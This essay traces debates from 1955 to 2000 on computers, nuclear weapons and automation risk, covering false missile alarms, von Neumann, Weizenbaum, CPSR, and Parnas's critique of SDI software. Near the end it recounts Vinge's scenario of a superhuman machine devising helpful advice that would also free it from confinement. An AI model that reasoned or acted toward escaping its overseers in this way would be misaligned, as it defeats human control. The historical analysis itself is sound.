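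Those who think the checks worked can point to this last figure. Warrior Maven, a defence website, cites it in a commentary that calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, took a similar view in a memorandum that Time quoted. He admitted that the automated parts of the system might occasionally give misleading signals, but told Carter there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. The Press (1980), a New Zealand newspaper, explained that American law also required a direct order from the President. It also quoted the Soviet news agency Tass's claim that the world had spent several minutes on the brink of nuclear war.

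Brown's assurance went further than his evidence. He also told Carter he considered the situation "very serious", and Odom, who had listened to the conference call on 3 June, called it "eerie". The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found weaknesses in the warning system. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (May 1981), GAO reported that the Air Force had begun to upgrade the computers in 1968 and still had not finished. GAO blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt computers that were inadequate for the job. In 1985 it told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Fixing the faulty 46-cent chip, along with the test procedures and facilities, cost more than $16 million.

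The absence of a launch is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each of the 147 possible threats had a 2 per cent chance of leading to a launch, there would still be about a 5 per cent probability of getting through all of them without one. At 98 such cases a year, a 2 per cent chance would mean about two launches a year. The true chance was surely far lower, because most cases never came near the President, but we know this from the procedures rather than from the absence of a launch.

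The procedures did not always restrain people, either. The Harvard Crimson reported that during the alarm of 3 June, the Pacific Command's aircraft took off after the commander of NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Aircraft can turn back, but the Soviet Union might have seen such preparations and responded with its own, which the Americans could then have taken as confirmation of an attack.

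The need for human judgement depended on what had failed. In November 1979 and June 1980 the sensors worked but the computers displayed false data, so officers only had to compare the two. A machine could have done this if its designers had required independent sensors to agree before it acted. In October 1960 and September 1983 the sensors themselves were wrong. Petrov had no second sensor that could settle the question in time, and had to ask whether an attack with five missiles made sense. The officer at NORAD took into account that Khrushchev was in New York. A computer could have used these facts only if someone had thought of them beforehand. Petrov's decision may not have prevented a war, since his superiors would still have had to order a launch, but it meant that they did not receive a false report with his endorsement.

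Human judgement could also have made matters worse. Khrushchev's visit to New York was a reason to doubt the radar, but if the same echoes had come during the Cuban missile crisis two years later, an officer who considered what the Soviet Union was likely to do might have found them easier to believe.

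## Does the danger lie in any one invention at all?

When a missile launch depends on a computer's warning, it is hard to say whether the missile or the computer is the danger. Some writers had already refused to choose between them. John von Neumann, who helped design both the atomic bomb and the electronic computer, blamed the growth of technological power on a planet of fixed size. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul and the American critics Lewis Mumford and Langdon Winner blamed large systems of methods and organisations, while the philosopher Günther Anders blamed the limits of human imagination. Others replied that bombs and computers are only tools, and that the danger lies in whoever uses them.

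These views are broad enough to fit almost any disaster, so it helps to ask what a government that accepted them would do, and whether they explain why governments have restrained some technologies and not others.

### Von Neumann's argument from the size of the earth

Von Neumann published "Can We Survive Technology?" in Fortune in June 1955, while serving on the Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that faster transport and communications had not made large undertakings much quicker, because human habits and reaction times mostly set their pace. Instead, people had used the extra speed to operate over larger areas in the same time.

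Suppose a government must get troops to a revolt within a week. If they march 30 kilometres a day, it can control places up to 210 kilometres away. Trains that cover 600 kilometres a day extend this to 4,200 kilometres. No two places on earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so aircraft that average 3,000 kilometres a day can reach all of them, and anything faster only gives people less time to react.

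Von Neumann thought the world had reached or nearly reached this limit. By 1940 even the larger countries of western Europe were too small to survive a major military defeat. Soon, he wrote, existing nations would be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. Nuclear weapons had completed this change, but he thought better aircraft and communications might have completed it without them.

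He did rank the dangers by urgency. Weapons, tension between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the revolutions in Asia were the immediate problems, and "these first things must come first". He then looked ahead to 1980 and discussed automation alongside cheap energy, better communications and control of the climate. He reported that the largest computers performed millions of "preplanned" actions a second with only a few errors a day or week. He expected people to use them for economic and military planning, and did not discuss whether they might escape their makers' control.

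Von Neumann was more worried about the climate. He calculated that if the dust from the Krakatoa eruption of 1883 had stayed in the stratosphere for fifteen years instead of about three, it might have cooled the world by six degrees Fahrenheit. The last ice age had been only fifteen degrees colder than the present. To warm the climate, people could melt ice fields by spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over them, for about what it had cost to build the railways. He expected such interventions within a few decades, and thought they could lead to "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined". He wrote that once global climate control was possible, "perhaps all our present involvements will seem simple". Even with the "perhaps", this is as close as he came in the essay to naming something worse than nuclear war.

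Robinson writes in *Brilliant polymath, troubled person* (2021) that von Neumann favoured introducing these techniques and thought they would unite nations. Von Neumann's essay does not support this. He predicted that climate control would tie countries' affairs together more closely than the threat of war had, but he saw this as a source of conflict. He also remarked that creating a new ice age to annoy others, or a tropical age to please everybody, was not necessarily rational.

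He concluded that the danger was intrinsic to technological power, because the techniques that create it are useful or closely related to useful ones. It did not come from the "particular perverse destructiveness of one particular invention". His own career is a good example. Fortune noted in its introduction to the essay that a computer he had created, often called MANIAC, had played a key role in building the hydrogen bomb and had also produced new knowledge of the weather.

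### What did he tell his wife in 1945?

A well-known story suggests that von Neumann privately feared the computer more than the bomb. According to The Nation's *The World John von Neumann Built*, he came home from Los Alamos in the spring of 1945 and told his wife Klári that he and his colleagues were creating "a monster whose influence is going to change history". He then began to talk about future computing machines and became even more agitated, and Klári gave him sleeping pills and a strong drink. He foresaw disaster if people could not keep pace with what they created.

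Other versions make a stronger claim. In The Economist's *John von Neumann, not the coldest of cold warriors* (2021), von Neumann is still at Los Alamos when he tells Klári that the computer will one day be more important than the bomb and potentially more dangerous. André Ourednik's preface to *L'Homme qui venait du futur*, the French edition of Bhattacharya's biography, goes further and describes trances and nightmares in which the descendants of von Neumann's computers destroyed humanity.

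The story comes from Klári's unfinished memoir, which the Computer History Museum's *There at the Creation* (2022) calls "A Grasshopper in Very Tall Grass". Robinson dates the memoir to after von Neumann's death in 1957, and Klári died on 10 November 1963, according to the Library of Congress' *John Von Neumann and Klára Dán Von Neumann Papers*. She therefore wrote down the conversation at least twelve years after it took place. By then computers ran the American air defences and Wiener had warned in *Science* about machines that learned, so she could easily have made her husband's remarks fit later events.

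She was still an unusually good witness, because she had written code for the first computer simulations of nuclear explosions, in 1948, and so knew both technologies first-hand. The date is also plausible. Von Neumann's design for a stored-program computer began to circulate in June 1945, and Dyson, in *An Artificially Created Universe*, writes that work on von Neumann's machine at Princeton began late that year.

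The memoir is fair evidence that computers troubled von Neumann in 1945, but much weaker evidence of his exact words or of a considered judgement that computers were the greater danger. He could have been more agitated about computers without thinking them more dangerous. The fear that people would not keep pace with their creations also applies to bombs, and in 1955 he applied it to technology in general. The essay is better evidence of his settled view because he wrote it himself and published it under his own name. As an atomic energy commissioner, he might have had reasons to play down the danger of nuclear weapons in public, but he put them first.

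### Why some bans have held

Von Neumann called banning particular technologies a "pseudosolution". He thought attempts to separate useful subjects from harmful ones would fail within a decade. Countries would also gain by cheating, so somebody would have to enforce a ban worldwide. But an authority strong enough to do that could exist only if nations had already solved their political problems. He expected people to accept such limits only after the disasters they feared had happened.

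Von Neumann preferred to abolish war, though he doubted that fear of destruction would be enough to achieve it. That left a long series of small, correct decisions, which would require "patience, flexibility, intelligence". This advice is sensible but gives a government little help in identifying the correct decisions. Ourednik writes that in the 1950s von Neumann recommended a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

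Governments have since restrained several technologies without a world authority. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. Each could detect the others' tests in the air from far away. They went on testing underground, where cheating was harder to detect. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most other countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have the weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

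Hong attributes both treaties to mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side will attack because the other could still destroy it in return. The American government adopted that name only after the 1963 treaty, but the reasoning was older. A state that already had enough weapons to deter an attack could give up some ways of improving them and still deter one.

Other cases are closer to what von Neumann predicted. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which provided for no routine inspections, and then secretly enlarged its programme to make them. Von Neumann had also predicted that states would use weather control as soon as they had it, and from 1967 to 1972 the United States seeded clouds over North Vietnamese supply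 routes to prolong the rains. Yet in 1977 governments agreed to a convention against the hostile use of such techniques, though they gave up little by doing so, since rain-making had not proved very effective as a weapon.

Von Neumann was right that nobody can cleanly divide nuclear physics or biology into useful and harmful parts. But a government can leave the science alone and forbid a particular act, such as exploding a bomb in the atmosphere. Such bans have worked best where other countries could detect a violation, or where nobody lost much by complying.

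### Ellul, Mumford and Winner on systems

Von Neumann still hoped for good judgement, but Ellul doubted that anyone was in a position to exercise it. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he used the word "technique" for every method that people have refined for efficiency, including those of administration and propaganda. Once people judge methods by efficiency alone, he argued, they have nothing left to decide. An army that rejects a better weapon loses to one that adopts it. Ellul concluded, in a passage that Hong quotes, that there "can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy". On the atomic bomb, he cited the French politician Jacques Soustelle's remark that because it was possible, it was necessary.

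Ellul attributed autonomy to a whole system of people and methods, which could exist without computers. His argument therefore differs from Ashby's and Good's, which concerned machines that choose their own aims. He saw the bomb and the computer as products of the same search for efficiency, and getting rid of either would not change that search.

Rivalry often works this way, as Lem's character argued about strategic computers. But governments have left possible weapons unbuilt. No state is known to have made Szilard's cobalt bomb, and the three governments that signed the 1963 treaty gave up a convenient way of testing warheads. Ellul could reply that a cobalt bomb is an inefficient weapon and that underground tests were good enough. If an invention counts as efficient whenever people adopt it and inefficient whenever they reject it, though, nothing could show that he was wrong. He also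 gave governments no programme, and on his theory they could hardly carry one out, because technique already shapes how they work.

In a 1964 article, Mumford called the inventors of nuclear bombs and computers the "pyramid builders of our own age". He distinguished democratic technics, which people can adapt to their own purposes, from authoritarian technics, which demand uniformity and serve the system. The old authoritarian systems depended on people who might disobey, a serious weakness that Mumford thought automation had removed. He called the result a megamachine, a combination of technology and bureaucracy that could escape the control of even the managers at the top.

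This is why the computer and the bomb are worse together. A pharaoh needed thousands of labourers to build a pyramid, who could all stop work. A missile force needs far fewer people, and every step a computer takes over removes another person who might refuse. Mumford wanted to cut such systems back until people could intervene in them again. His favourite example was John Glenn, the first American to orbit the earth, who took over his spacecraft's controls in 1962 when the automatic system began to fail.

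A government could follow this advice by requiring manual controls, independent crews and time to reconsider. Glenn, however, could take over only because engineers had given him controls and taught him to use them. Human intervention also carries risks, since an officer who can refuse an order to fire may also be able to fire without one. The United States began fitting electronic locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent this. The locks limited the disobedience that Mumford valued, but they also made the weapons safer.

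Winner took up the same problem in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Hong takes from it the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's remark that people were becoming the servants of the machine they had created to serve them. Winner described "reverse adaptation", in which an organisation adjusts its aims to suit the means it already has. An air force that owns a fleet of bombers, for instance, has a reason to keep finding targets for them. Nobody in the organisation has to want this, and each official may be doing his job well. Winner's explanation does not require a machine with a will, so it is compatible with Samuel's view.

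In a 1980 essay Winner added that some technologies shape the organisations that own them. An atomic bomb is so dangerous that its owners need a strict, centralised chain of command, whatever their politics. This reverses part of Mumford's account, because here the weapon creates the authoritarian organisation. Winner's argument also gives governments a reason to examine a technology carefully before adopting it, since the institutions that grow up around it will later defend it.

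Winner suggested temporarily disconnecting parts of existing systems to find out how far people had come to depend on them. This is a good way to learn about a computer that schedules trains, but a poor way to learn about nuclear deterrence, where a single failure could be catastrophic.

### Anders on making more than one can imagine

In *The Obsolescence of Human Beings* (1956), Anders argued that the danger lies in a gap between two human abilities, because what people can make has outgrown what they can imagine or feel. He later called his contemporaries inverted utopians, since ordinary utopians imagine a world they cannot produce, while the makers of the bomb had produced something they could not imagine. A person can grieve for one victim and perhaps for ten, but grief does not grow in proportion when 100,000 people die.

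Modern work widens the gap by dividing a task among many people. Someone who machines a valve or checks the weather does a harmless job and sees no victims. Anders's example was Claude Eatherly, the American pilot whose aircraft reported clear skies over Hiroshima on the morning of the attack. Eatherly later attempted suicide twice, was in and out of mental hospitals, and was arrested for fraud. In letters published in the early 1960s, Anders described him as a former screw in a military machine who wanted to be human again. Eatherly is weak evidence for the theory, however, because the journalist William Bradford Huie investigated his life and concluded in *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964) that his story of guilt was largely a myth.

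Herman Kahn's work suggests the better objection that people can calculate what they cannot picture. Engineers design bridges for loads that nobody can feel, and Kahn tried to plan for nuclear war the same way. According to Hong, he estimated that such a war would kill between 40 and 80 million American civilians, and that advance preparation could keep the figure near the lower end. He also reported that most Americans would accept between 10 and 60 million deaths. Sixty million was a third of the population. Calculation helped Kahn compare one war with another. But if people accept a range that wide, the numbers probably no longer mean much to them, which is Anders's point.

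Anders's argument may also help explain the 1963 treaty. People had seen photographs of the Japanese fishermen who fell ill after the Bravo test, and parents worried about radioactive fallout in their children's milk. The treaty dealt with this harm, which was easy to picture, and left in place the arsenals that could kill hundreds of millions. This is only a partial explanation, because governments also had diplomatic reasons for not going further.

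A government that agreed with Anders would try to make officials face the consequences of their small part in the work, and would protect those who refused to do it. Eatherly asked Anders whether nuclear scientists might withhold their work until someone they trusted controlled it. Berkeley made a similar appeal to computer specialists in 1972. Such refusals work only if those who refuse are hard to replace, and a large weapons laboratory can usually find someone else.

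### Are only the users dangerous?

The Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont thought the attention to things was misplaced. Hong quotes him as calling it absurd to control the bomb, because "what we need to control is man". In February 1964 U.S. News & World Report asked Robert Fano about the danger of computers. Fano directed Project MAC, MIT's programme to build a computer that more than a hundred people could use at once. He answered that a computer might be dangerous in the hands of an irresponsible person, like a knife, but that nobody would think of banning knives.

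The comparison leaves out how much damage a single user can do. Suppose that one owner in 100,000 will misuse any tool to kill. If 200 million people own knives and each killer has one victim, 2,000 people die. If only 1,000 people own a device that can kill a million, the chance that one of them misuses it is about 1 in 100, but the expected number of deaths is 10,000. Even if the fault lies entirely with the user, a government has good reason to ban the device but not the knives.

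A disaster can also happen without an irresponsible user. In June 1980, a faulty chip set off a false alarm that nobody intended. Fano's view suits a tool that does nothing until somebody uses it, and by 1964 many computers no longer worked that way.

Fano wanted governments to act. He compared the progress of computers to a river, which nobody can keep from the sea but which engineers can control with dams. Wiener, interviewed in the same issue, agreed that people could not unlearn how to build computers. But he pointed out that people had restrained technical advances more than once, and that they did not have to use a new weapon as soon as it existed. The treaties of the following years support his point, since they limited what states could build, test or use without restricting the knowledge itself.

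Soviet writers also blamed the users, but they meant a class of owners instead of irresponsible individuals. In 1953 an article in the philosophy journal *Voprosy filosofii*, signed "Materialist", accused Western capitalists of wanting thinking machines because machines do not go on strike. Official opinion of computers then changed completely. Andrei Kolmogorov, the leading Soviet mathematician, argued in a 1961 lecture that people could in principle build a thinking machine, and called the fear of such machines foolish. His case was mainly scientific, but the Communist Party made a political one in its new programme that year, declaring that only socialism could use the revolution in nuclear energy and automation for the good of society. By 1964 Wiener could list Soviet institutes for the subject in eight cities.

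This argument is somewhat convincing for the harm Wiener feared in the 1940s, because who owns an automatic factory affects who suffers when it replaces workers. It is much less convincing for weapons. The Party adopted its programme on 31 October 1961, one day after the Soviet Union exploded the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested. The same state later built Perimeter and the satellite system that produced Petrov's false alarm. The social system cannot explain the test ban either, since capitalist and communist governments signed the same treaty.

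The political system did affect how soon the public learned of mistakes. Americans could read official reports on the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within two years. The Soviet public learned about Petrov's alarm only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

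## Why did computer scientists turn to weapons between 1965 and 1990?

The American reports on the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 worried some computer scientists, and in the early 1980s they organised against launch on warning, a military programme in artificial intelligence (AI) and President Reagan's plan for a missile defence. They feared that computers were too unreliable for the decisions governments wanted to give them, whereas Ashby and Good had described machines that might become too clever to control.

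### The missed deadlines of machine intelligence

By 1975, the end of the fifteen years in Shannon's prediction, nobody had built anything like the robot of science fiction. Herbert Simon had also predicted, in 1965, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Programs solved small problems in the laboratory, but the same methods usually failed on larger ones.

In Britain, the Science Research Council had to decide whether to keep funding AI research. According to *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* by John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named the field, the head of the Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge authority on fluid flow, to survey it. In the *Lighthill Report* (1972), Lighthill promised only to describe how AI looked to "a lay person" after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

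Lighthill saw some value in industrial automation and in computer models of the nervous system, but he thought general-purpose robots had been a disappointment. His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities that Minsky had illustrated with chess. Because of it, a program's success on a small problem is poor evidence of how it will do on a larger one.

The version of the *Lighthill Report* that the Council published (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) also contains replies from four researchers. McCarthy objected that Lighthill had left out the study of problem-solving for its own sake, separate from its use in factories or the study of brains. The Council nevertheless cut its support, and large-scale AI research survived at only a few British universities. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency let its main programme on speech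 recognition end in 1976.

These failures made autonomous machines look distant, which probably explains why few computer scientists worried about them. There is much less evidence that the failures turned anyone's attention to the danger of weapons. Lighthill was judging progress in AI and did not compare its dangers with those of weapons. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) uses archives and interviews to study Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), the main group in the later campaigns. It traces CPSR's origins to fear of nuclear war, which Reagan's election had increased, and does not name the setbacks in AI as a cause.

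The dates also fit badly with the idea that disappointment with AI drove the change. If it had, the campaign should have started in the mid-1970s and faded as the money returned. But CPSR began in 1981, eight years after the Lighthill report, when companies were investing in AI again. There was also an older tradition of protest. Berkeley had written about missile guidance in 1958, and a group called Computer People for Peace had organised across the United States during the Vietnam War.

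### Weizenbaum on programs nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had little interest in whether machines would surpass people. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning what people typed into questions or prompts to say more. People confided in it, though it understood nothing. *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985) reports that this reaction moved him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* adds that he was also motivated by working in a department that took Pentagon money during the Vietnam War, which made him feel that his work contradicted his beliefs.

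Weizenbaum left open the possibility of AI but argued that computers should not make certain decisions even if they could. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture on his book, lists legal cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as his examples. McCarthy had once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum replied that a computer might sometimes reach the correct verdict, but only on grounds that no human being should accept.

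His other argument was about large programs, which many programmers write over several years, each correcting faults without knowing the whole. Some leave, and eventually nobody can explain why the program produces a particular answer. Its owners cannot check the answer and are afraid to change the program, so they act on its output. In an MIT thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, Rosenberg (1980) also found a strong link between being unable to understand a system and having to trust it.

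Weizenbaum's leading examples came from the war in Southeast Asia. He wrote that officers in Vietnam who had no idea how their computers worked in effect let the machines choose which hamlets to bomb and which districts to declare free-fire zones, where troops could shoot at anyone. He also described how the Pentagon hid the bombing of Cambodia by using computers to convert true reports of air strikes into false ones. Senior officials who read the false reports believed they were seeing secret facts. The Cambodian case is weaker evidence for his argument, because somebody understood the program well enough to make it falsify the reports, but it shows how readily officials believed a computer's output.

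Another St Andrews lecture, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, retells Joseph Weizenbaum's story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They proposed the widespread use of landmines as a technical alternative, rather than opposing the bombing on moral grounds.

Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's warning that people may understand a machine's actions too late to correct them, and thought this had already happened. Wiener had argued from machines that were faster than their owners or had learned to outplay them, but Weizenbaum's argument applied to any program that nobody understood, even a slow and stupid one. It also avoids Samuel's objection, because hundreds of people may have put in everything a program contains without any of them being able to predict what it will do.

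In a review that he sent to The New York Times and circulated among colleagues, the biologist Joshua Lederberg found both sound analysis and "passionate pleading" in Weizenbaum's book (Lederberg 1976). McCarthy called it an unreasonable book. One difficulty with Weizenbaum's argument is that people often cannot explain their own judgements either, and an officer who picks hamlets by instinct may kill more civilians than a program would. Weizenbaum could answer that a court can question the officer and hold him responsible. But he admitted that the computer was only part of the trouble. *The Limits of Computation*, an article that applies the book to ChatGPT, quotes his view that computers had merely amplified existing social pressures. This view puts him close to Mumford, and he did not say whether machines or bombs were the greater danger.

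### Strategic Computing and its critics

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had earlier dropped speech recognition, announced a programme to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason like human experts. The plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), included three military demonstrations: a vehicle that drove itself, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help manage battles around an aircraft carrier. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million over five years, with annual spending rising from $50 million in 1984 to $150 million in 1986.

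DARPA argued that better computers would let American forces hold out against larger ones, and so make a major war less likely. To show what was wrong with existing computers, it described a recent conflict in which four aircraft approached a radar in a group and then split up in four directions. The radar kept tracking the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Programmers had to recreate the situation at home, write a correction and fly it out, which took several days. DARPA concluded that the armed forces needed machines that could adapt to surprises. It also expected a defence against nuclear missiles to require "almost complete reliance" on automation.

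The radar story also supports the other side, because the radar's designers had failed to foresee a simple manoeuvre. Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, leading members of CPSR, argued in 1984 that AI systems, like other computer systems, could act inappropriately in situations nobody had anticipated, and so should not make decisions with potentially devastating consequences.

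Ornstein had worked on SAGE, the air-defence system, early in his career. In 1981 he helped start an email list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto for colleagues worried about nuclear war. The group chose its name in 1982 and registered as a non-profit in 1983. It modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of doctors who campaigned against nuclear war. Finn and DuPont describe a disagreement about tactics. Suchman asked whether members should call military computing wrong or merely unworkable, and Smith wanted to concentrate on what computers could not do. Concentrating on technical limits gave the group authority, but it left members with little to say about a weapon that worked.

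The policy of launch on warning suited the technical approach well. Virginia Schaefer, a member of a similar group in Boston, had already attacked it in *'Launch On Warning'*, an article in the magazine Science for the People. Most people accept occasional computer errors in their bills, but she compared an error in the attack-warning system to the failure of a heart pacemaker, multiplied by millions. Clifford Johnson, who worked with CPSR, sued the Secretary of Defense. He claimed that the government was already using the policy, and that it left the president too little time to decide and took away Congress's power to declare war. The courts dismissed the case as a political question without ruling on his claims.

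The physicist Richard Garwin defended a limited form of the policy. He proposed that if American submarines ever became vulnerable, the United States could respond to a detected attack by launching about 50 unarmed missiles and arming them in flight with a coded signal. He calculated that random electrical noise was extremely unlikely to imitate the code. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, accepted the calculation but thought Garwin had addressed the wrong danger. The plan would have relied on satellites alone, without waiting for radar to confirm the attack, and the Soviet Union would have seen the missiles coming with no way to know that they were unarmed.

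### Parnas's case against the missile-defence software

In March 1983 Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was meant to shoot down missiles at several stages of flight, with a network of computers controlling the defence. David Parnas, a software engineering expert, joined a panel that advised the programme on computing. He resigned in June 1985 and published eight short essays explaining why. He had spent years working on software for Navy aircraft and, as The New York Times (1985) reported, did not object to weapons development in general.

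Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 30 tonnes, an engineer can be fairly sure that it holds 20. In software, a tiny change in the input can send the program down a completely different path. A program that depends on 50 yes-or-no conditions has more than a million billion possible combinations, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 36 years. Programmers therefore test a small sample and correct the remaining faults as users find them. Parnas argued that the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would rule out this approach, for three reasons.

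The programmers would not know the requirements. A program that tells warheads from decoys has to rely on assumptions about how each one looks and moves, and the enemy could change both on the day of the attack. The programmers also could not know which sensors, computers and communication links would survive long enough to be used.

No one could test the Strategic Defense Initiative's missile defense system realistically, because the only full test would be a nuclear war. Even small changes to an aircraft's software require trials on the ground and then in flight, and faults still appear in combat.

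Finally, a missile attack would be over before programmers could correct any faults in the software. Military software became reliable through corrections made while it was in use. Parnas recalled programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter, and notes on faults covering the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam.

Parnas then considered three proposed remedies. Mathematicians could prove that a program meets its specification, but the proofs he had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines, and a Pentagon study estimated that SDI would need 6 to 10 million. Automatic programming, in which a computer writes the program from a specification, would not help if the specification was wrong. AI in 1985 mostly meant copying the rules that human experts use, and he doubted that any expert could reliably tell warheads from decoys. Today's systems learn from examples, so that objection no longer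 applies, but they would still lack examples of a real attack. Wiener had described the same problem in machines that train for nuclear war.

### The reply from SDI's supporters

McCarthy replied within weeks of Parnas's resignation, writing in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. He was right about that, but a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and Parnas's main complaint was that nobody could write a trustworthy specification.

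The Eastport Study Group, a panel of experts working for the Pentagon, agreed that software was SDI's main problem but blamed designs that needed tight central coordination. It proposed battle stations that could work mostly on their own, so that a fault in one would not disable the others. Parnas and Borning objected that each station would then have to do nearly everything the whole system did, and that stations would still need to share data to track warheads.

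The benefit of the Eastport design depends on whether its parts fail independently. Suppose an enemy fires 8,000 warheads at three layers of defence, each of which misses 10 per cent. Only 8 warheads get through if the misses are unrelated, but 800 get through if the same trick fools all three layers.

Nobody built the full system, so nobody found out whether its software would have worked. The government spent $22 billion in eight years, and the Clinton administration gave up the plan for a space-based shield in 1993. Parnas had made a strong case that nobody could know beforehand whether the software would work, though he had not proved that it would fail. His argument was enough to defeat Reagan's stated aim, because a country could safely give up its own missiles only if it trusted the shield, but it did not defeat the more modest aim of making an attacker less certain of success. Defences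 against short-range rockets have since worked fairly well, but their engineers can test them against real rockets and improve them after each attack.

### Borning on computer failure and nuclear war

Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and a member of CPSR, applied similar reasoning to existing weapons. He thought a computer could be unreliable even when it worked as designed, because its designers might have intended the wrong thing. Before the false alarm of October 1960, nobody had considered the moon when specifying what the radar system should do, so proving that the program met its specification would not have prevented the alarm.

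Borning also doubted that engineers could remove faults just by working longer. He cited an estimate that 20 to 50 per cent of corrections introduce a new error. At those rates, clearing 100 errors takes an average of 125 to 200 corrections, and more if the program's purpose keeps changing. Spare equipment can also cause trouble. The first space shuttle had four identical main computers and a fifth as a backup. A correction to an earlier fault left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would start out of step with each other, and the launch was delayed when they did.

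His greatest concern was several errors coinciding in a crisis. On the night of 5 November 1956, with Soviet troops crushing the uprising in Hungary and British and French forces attacking Egypt, American commanders in Europe received reports of unknown jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down over Syria, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. One American general feared that the reports might set off NATO's plan for a massive nuclear attack. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

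Borning treated the American and Soviet forces as a single system because each side's alerts could set off the other's, as the alarm of June 1980 might have done. Defenders of the warning systems argued that satellites and radars were unlikely to be wrong at the same time. Borning answered that supposedly separate safeguards can share a weakness. In 1975, for example, a fire in one cable tray disabled many of the safeguards at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama.

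He thought the United States had come nowhere near firing its missiles in 1979 or 1980, and that an isolated computer error was probably not a primary risk of nuclear war. The 1956 episode shows that errors can coincide, but not how often they do. He recommended technical improvements, but concluded that the threat of nuclear war was a political problem that needed a political solution. Later safety engineers have drawn stricter technical conclusions from similar reasoning. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* recommends keeping AI out of nuclear command and control altogether, because nobody can give enough assurance that it is safe.

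The focus on weapons was not a judgement that bombs were more dangerous than independent machines. Borning and Parnas treated AI as one more unreliable component, and neither considered a machine with aims of its own. CPSR did honour an earlier critic of such machines by naming its main prize the Norbert Wiener Award, which it gave to Parnas in 1987 and Weizenbaum in 1988.

CPSR's membership peaked at 3,100 in 1988–89 and fell quickly as the Cold War ended. The group turned increasingly to privacy and free speech online, aided by a $275,000 donation from the new Electronic Frontier Foundation. By 1993, when the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge revived Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in an essay, computer scientists no longer had a large movement against nuclear weapons.

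## How did machine autonomy come to be ranked above nuclear war?

Good had predicted an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, but had also hoped that the machines would make peace between America and Russia. Vernor Vinge revived the prediction but did not express that hope. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He based this mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

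Vinge thought Good had not followed his own idea to "its most disturbing consequences". Such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He argued that laws would not stop anyone from building it, because the economic and military advantages of automation are so great that a ban would only ensure that somebody else built it first. Its makers could not safely lock it up either. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A prisoner could spend a year devising helpful advice that would also set him free, and only half a minute would have passed for the masters.

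Vinge shared Wiener's worry about speed, but he also imagined a machine trying to escape its confinement. He called human extinction one possibility and put no probability on it, so readers could not weigh it against nuclear war. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, recall that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher, had argued in 1988 for pressing ahead. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he accepted that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but thought a culture had to grow quickly to survive other dangers, such as deadly viruses and asteroids.

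### Joy's comparison with nuclear weapons

Unlike Vinge, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, compared new technologies with weapons. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) were more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy thought the new technologies would need neither, so "knowledge alone" would let a small group, or even one person, cause mass destruction. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories.

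His other reason was that the new technologies could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a robot or an engineered microbe that copies itself every hour would become nearly 17 million after a day. The worst case he described was "gray goo", tiny machines that multiply until they consume all life on earth.

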